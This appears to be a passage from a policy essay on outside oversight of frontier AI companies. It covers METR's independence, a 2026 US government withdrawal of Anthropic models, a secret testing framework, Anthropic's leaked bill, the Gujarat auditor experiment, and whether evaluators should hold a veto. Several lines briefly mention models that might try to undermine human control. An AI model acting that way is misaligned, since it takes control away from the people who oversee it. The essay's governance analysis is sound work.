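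METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the project. It offered participants a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company drop out without the public knowing. But it gave them only a week's notice of the final report and no right to approve it.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. A bank supervisor works for a government that can restrict the bank's business, while METR can only publish its findings or stop working with the company. He is less convincing if he means that METR makes no difference. He wrote a month before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, and METR has since publicly contradicted Anthropic on the most important threshold in Anthropic's policy, which a captured evaluator would probably have avoided doing.

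### What governments can already stop

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

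Neither company's safety framework mattered in the June withdrawal. Even if Amodei and the RSO approved a release and the board agreed, a government department could still undo it. This is the strongest power any outsider has used over a frontier company, and it came from a law with no test of whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

Officially, the US has only a voluntary system. In May, the Commerce Department reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, Trump ordered officials to write a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Although the order states that it creates no licensing requirement, Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. That description is fair if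 companies think refusing a request could lead to another order like the one in June.

The secrecy makes this harder to judge. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing that week. Companies that weren't invited might have had to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) covers the same meeting. In November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Without the details, developers can't plan for the standard, and the public can't tell whether officials are testing for biological weapons or for something else.

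#### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's five principles

Anthropic has proposed a much narrower government power. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They also had reason to worry about a clause that would override some state laws. Anthropic said its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

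The court test protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it would be very hard to meet. In the first section's imaginary example, a study of 40 volunteers gave an unclear result for the model Heron. That result justifies a larger study before release, but it falls far short of proving an imminent catastrophe. A government lawyer would therefore lose, and the company could launch Heron the next day. Although a test like this works for a model that is already causing harm, it wouldn't delay the release of one that nobody has studied properly.

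On November 30, in the essay that announced Anthropic's pause, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people
- pacing the frontier, meaning limits on how fast the most advanced AI develops

The last two go well beyond reviewing a company's paperwork. Someone would have to be able to enforce a speed limit, and a company that exceeded it would have to slow down even if its executives thought the model was safe. The leaked bill's court test would be a poor way to enforce a speed limit, because a company could break the limit long before anyone could prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei says the outline is still at an early stage.

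### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to set up outside review comes from Gujarat, India, where large polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as Anthropic chooses its evaluators and pays Accenture.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

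- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent staff went back to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors wrote down a figure just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations, probably because a plant that broke the limit could no longer rely on the auditor to hide it.

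This is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt an audit, because the researchers randomly chose which plants got the new system. It doesn't show which of the changes caused the improvement, and central payment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy in AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney again and compare the two numbers, but two honest experts can read the same evidence about a model and disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over the July models. An AI version could give a second team the same access for a random fifth of reviews, then compare what the two teams found and, later, which had predicted problems better. Random assignment is also harder when only a few groups have the skills, because a company would soon get to know all of the evaluators if only three were qualified.

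The fund is much easier. If six developers each paid $30 million a year into a fund run by an independent body, the body would have $180 million a year to spend, and no evaluator would lose its income by criticizing one of them. The amounts are invented, but each is well below what Anthropic expects to invest with Accenture. Until such a fund exists, the LTBT could choose the reviewers itself instead of approving management's choice.

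### Should an outsider have a veto?

An outside veto would let someone with no financial stake in a release stop it. A government also has a legitimacy that founders and nonprofits lack, because voters can replace it.

A rule that binds every developer would also ease the worry that a company pausing alone would hand the lead to a careless competitor. Anthropic accepts this in its own policy, writing that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate. Such a system would be close to licensing, and much stronger than the court test in Anthropic's leaked bill.

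But an outsider may not know enough to use a veto well. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people talk too readily about "auditing" AI companies when the science of how humans might lose control of AI is so young. Companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could prove false, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can debate it openly and develop standards.

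Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, also worries that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, EconoTimes reports. An evaluator who tests a model without the software that lets it act as an agent may badly underestimate what it can do.

This is a good argument against giving METR or Accenture a veto now, but a weaker one for leaving the veto with the company, because its executives rely on the same young science and have a stronger incentive to believe a reassuring result.

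Publishing everything could help attackers and competitors, and each new organization with access is another place secrets could leak from. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to unreleased models would be a far more attractive target.

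Delay is a serious problem for outside review. A 30-day review would take up more than 60% of the seven weeks between Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and METR's review of the February report took 63 days from the start of the official process to publication. Embedded evaluators could avoid much of the delay by following a model through training, so they already know it when the company wants a decision.

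Governments can be captured too by the industries they regulate, or be reluctant to impose a cost, as US regulators were when they let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running. Outside approval can also make it less clear who is responsible. If an evaluator approves a model that then helps someone build a weapon, the company will cite the approval in its defense. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. That is the right rule, and a law could enforce it by stating that an evaluator's approval is no defense.

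A temporary hold would avoid some of these problems. An outside reviewer who saw the same evidence as the executives could delay a release for, say, 14 days by sending written objections to a regulator. The regulator could extend the hold only by persuading a court that the company had not shown its safeguards to be adequate, which is much easier than proving that a catastrophe is imminent. In Heron's case, two weeks would be enough time to ask a judge to require another six-week study. The company would lose little if the objection was weak, and the reviewer would never make the final decision.
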